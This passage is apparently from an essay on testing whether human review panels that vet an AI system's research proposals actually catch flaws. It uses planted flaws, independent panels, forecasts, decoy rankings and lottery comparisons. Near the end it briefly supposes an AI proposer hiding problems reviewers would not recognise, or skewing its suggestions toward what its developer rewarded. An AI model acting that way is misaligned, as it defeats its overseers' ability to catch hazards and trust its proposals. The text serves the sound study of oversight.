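A panel that catches 12 of 20 planted flaws might be missing anywhere from one flaw in five to almost two in three. One that catches all 30 of 30 could still be missing nearly one in ten. As calculated earlier for vetoes, a panel needs a catch rate of about 99% per proposal to have a 90% chance of stopping all ten harmful proposals. To demonstrate that rate, it would have to catch 299 planted flaws in a row, which would take about 25 years if the laboratory planted three a quarter.

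The overall figure also doesn't show whether reviewers miss one kind of flaw more than another. The 12 catches might be all ten of the missing comparison groups and only two of the ten fire hazards. Ten of each is a small sample, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, and the laboratory should bring in a safety specialist before it plants any more flaws.

The laboratory could get results sooner by holding a special session in which 20 of 40 proposals are flawed. The chemists would probably be more suspicious than usual, though, so the session would measure what they can catch when they are looking for flaws. The few flaws planted in ordinary lists would show what they normally catch. If they catch a much larger share in the special session, the panel has the knowledge to spot the flaws but isn't using it in ordinary reviews.

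### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

A panel's approval rate alone doesn't show whether its reviewers are evaluating proposals or rubber-stamping them. Suppose that two laboratories ask their panels to judge each proposal separately, and both panels approve 95%. In the first laboratory, 95% of the proposals are sound and the reviewers reject the other 5%. In the second, the reviewers read nothing and reject one proposal in 20 to make it look as if they are reviewing them.

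A low approval rate is just as uninformative. The battery panel rejects 25 of every 30 proposals because it has money for only five, and it would reject just as many without reading them.

Planted flaws separate the two laboratories because they change only the quality of the proposals. If the careful panel catches 90% of serious flaws and the careless one rejects 5% of whatever it sees, five planted flaws are almost enough to tell them apart. The careful panel would reject at least three of the five 99% of the time, and the careless panel about 0.1% of the time. A few planted flaws can therefore quickly reveal that a review catches almost nothing, though proving that a review is very good can take decades. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code was also a planted-flaw test, and most testers failed it.

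### Giving the same list to separate panels

A planted flaw shows whether reviewers notice a definite mistake, but most of the 30 proposals will be neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The laboratory can give the whole list to a second panel to see whether the first panel's choices among these proposals reflect more than chance. The panels must not talk to each other, and each should get the proposals in a different random order without the AI's ratings.

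If both panels chose five of the 30 proposals at random, they would share 0.83 choices on average, and three or more only 2.2% of the time. Three shared choices in one quarter would therefore be fairly good evidence of a common standard. If the average stayed close to 0.83 over several quarters, that would be a bad result, because it would mean that which proposals get funded depends mostly on who is on the panel. This wouldn't be surprising, given how often conference committees and grant reviewers disagree.

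Two panels may disagree even though both are choosing well, for example if one wants cheap batteries and the other wants safe ones. The laboratory can check for this by having each panel rank its aims before it sees the list of proposals. Panels can also agree because they believe the same false theory, and the laboratory needs experimental results to rule that out.

### Forecasts made before the decision

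Reviewers can forecast each experiment's chance of success before the panel decides, and the laboratory can later compare their Brier scores with the score from always forecasting its usual success rate. If 30% of its experiments succeed, always forecasting 30% gives a score of 0.21, and lower scores are better. Reviewers who don't score below 0.21 are adding no information about which experiments will work, even if about 30% of the experiments succeed as predicted.

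Asking the chemists for the forecast twice tests the review itself. They give one probability after reading only a one-sentence summary and another after reading the whole proposal. If the second set of forecasts is no more accurate, the hours spent reading have not improved their predictions. The chemists may still have caught hazards, which these scores don't measure.

These scores take years to collect, and they leave out every proposal that the panel rejected.

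### Carrying out rejected proposals

The laboratory can fill this gap by carrying out a few rejected proposals chosen at random. A safety reviewer first removes anything that could cause harm, including every proposal the panel rejected as dangerous, and the organiser draws from the rest. The people who carry out the projects and measure the results shouldn't know which ones the panel approved, since a technician might take less care with a rejected project. It would be a bad sign for the panel's choices if the rejected proposals did as well as the approved ones.

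Suppose the battery laboratory uses one of its five places each quarter for a rejected proposal. If half of the approved experiments succeed and a fifth of the rejected ones do, the laboratory would need about 100 approved and 25 rejected experiments to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take a little over six years. An AI company whose experiments each take half an hour on one processor could run all 125 in under three days, so it has much less reason not to do the test.

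The better the panel's judgement, the more the laboratory loses by running this test. At a judging accuracy of 0.31, the panel's fifth choice is worth about 0.32 standard deviations more than the average proposal, and a random one from the remaining 26 is worth about 0.07 less than average. The laboratory therefore gives up about 0.39 standard deviations on one experiment a quarter. If the panel's judgement is worthless, it gives up nothing. A director who refuses to run the test because the random project would be a waste is assuming that the panel chooses better than chance, which is what the test is meant to check.

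This test can't measure how well the panel stops dangerous work, because nobody should carry out a dangerous proposal to see whether the panel was right. The laboratory has to rely on planted flaws to measure that.

### The AI's ranking and a lottery as rivals

A panel can pick good proposals just by following the AI's ranking. For example, the people who tested Robin's first drugs took its top five. To test for this in the battery laboratory, the organiser can give some reviewers a false ranking with five random proposals at the top. Reviewers who ignored the ranking would choose three or more of those five only 2.2% of the time. If reviewers regularly choose that many, they are following the ranking. The organiser has to tell them it was false before any money is spent.

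If the panel does choose independently, the laboratory can test whether its choices are better than the AI's. The chemists pick five proposals without seeing the ranking, and the laboratory compares these with the AI's top five. Proposals on both lists can't show who chooses better, so the laboratory carries out pairs of projects, each with one chosen only by the panel and one chosen only by the AI. If both were equally good at choosing, the panel's project would do better in 15 or more of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time. It would be a bad result if the two never disagreed, and a worse one if the AI's choices usually did better, because the panel's overrides would then be making the research worse, as Green warned. The laboratory might still keep the panel to guard against hazards or set priorities, but it could no longer justify the panel as a way to pick better science.

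A lottery is a weaker rival, and a panel that can't beat it is in serious trouble. The laboratory draws proposals at random from all the safe ones on the list and compares their results with those of the panel's choices. The number it needs depends on how good the panel is:

| Panel's judging accuracy (ρ) | Average advantage over a lottery | Experiments needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.45 standard deviations | About 78 |
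| 0.75 | 1.08 standard deviations | About 14 |

These figures assume an 80% chance of detecting the advantage and results that measure each project's worth exactly. At 20 experiments a year, the battery laboratory would need about a year and a half to confirm that an excellent panel beats a lottery, and almost eight years for a mediocre panel. A panel's failure to beat the lottery in the first year would therefore be weak evidence against it. Several laboratories with similar proposals could combine their results if they agreed in advance on how to measure success.

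Langer and colleagues point out that an organisation also has to decide how often to repeat its tests, for example after an update to the AI or a change of staff. Slow research makes this difficult. By the time the battery laboratory finishes a six-year comparison, it will probably have a different proposer and several new chemists. It could repeat a short planted-flaw test with each new model and use the slower comparisons to learn about reviewing in general.

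### What the tests can't reach

People can plant only the flaws they know about. If the panel catches 30 of 30, the estimate that it catches at least 90% applies to flaws like those 30, but not to a new electrolyte that gives off a toxic gas through a reaction nobody has described. A proposer that understands the chemistry better than the testers may make mistakes they would never think of, or hide a problem in a way they wouldn't recognise.

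The laboratory can make the test a little more realistic by using old proposals. It could collect 20 that other reviewers approved years ago and that failed for reasons discovered later, then give them to chemists who don't know what happened. The chemists would probably catch fewer of these flaws than of the planted ones, and the difference would suggest how much the planted-flaw test overstates their ability to catch flaws. But this test would still leave out flaws that nobody has found.

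The tests also cover only the proposals on the list. Suppose the proposer never suggests replacing lithium with sodium, perhaps because its developer rewarded it for quick results. The chemists could catch every planted flaw, forecast well and beat the lottery and the AI's ranking, and the laboratory would still miss what might have been its best project. The laboratory could ask outside chemists to write their own lists, or check each year whether rival laboratories had succeeded with ideas its proposer never suggested. Either method would reveal some of the missing ideas, but only those that someone else had thought of.
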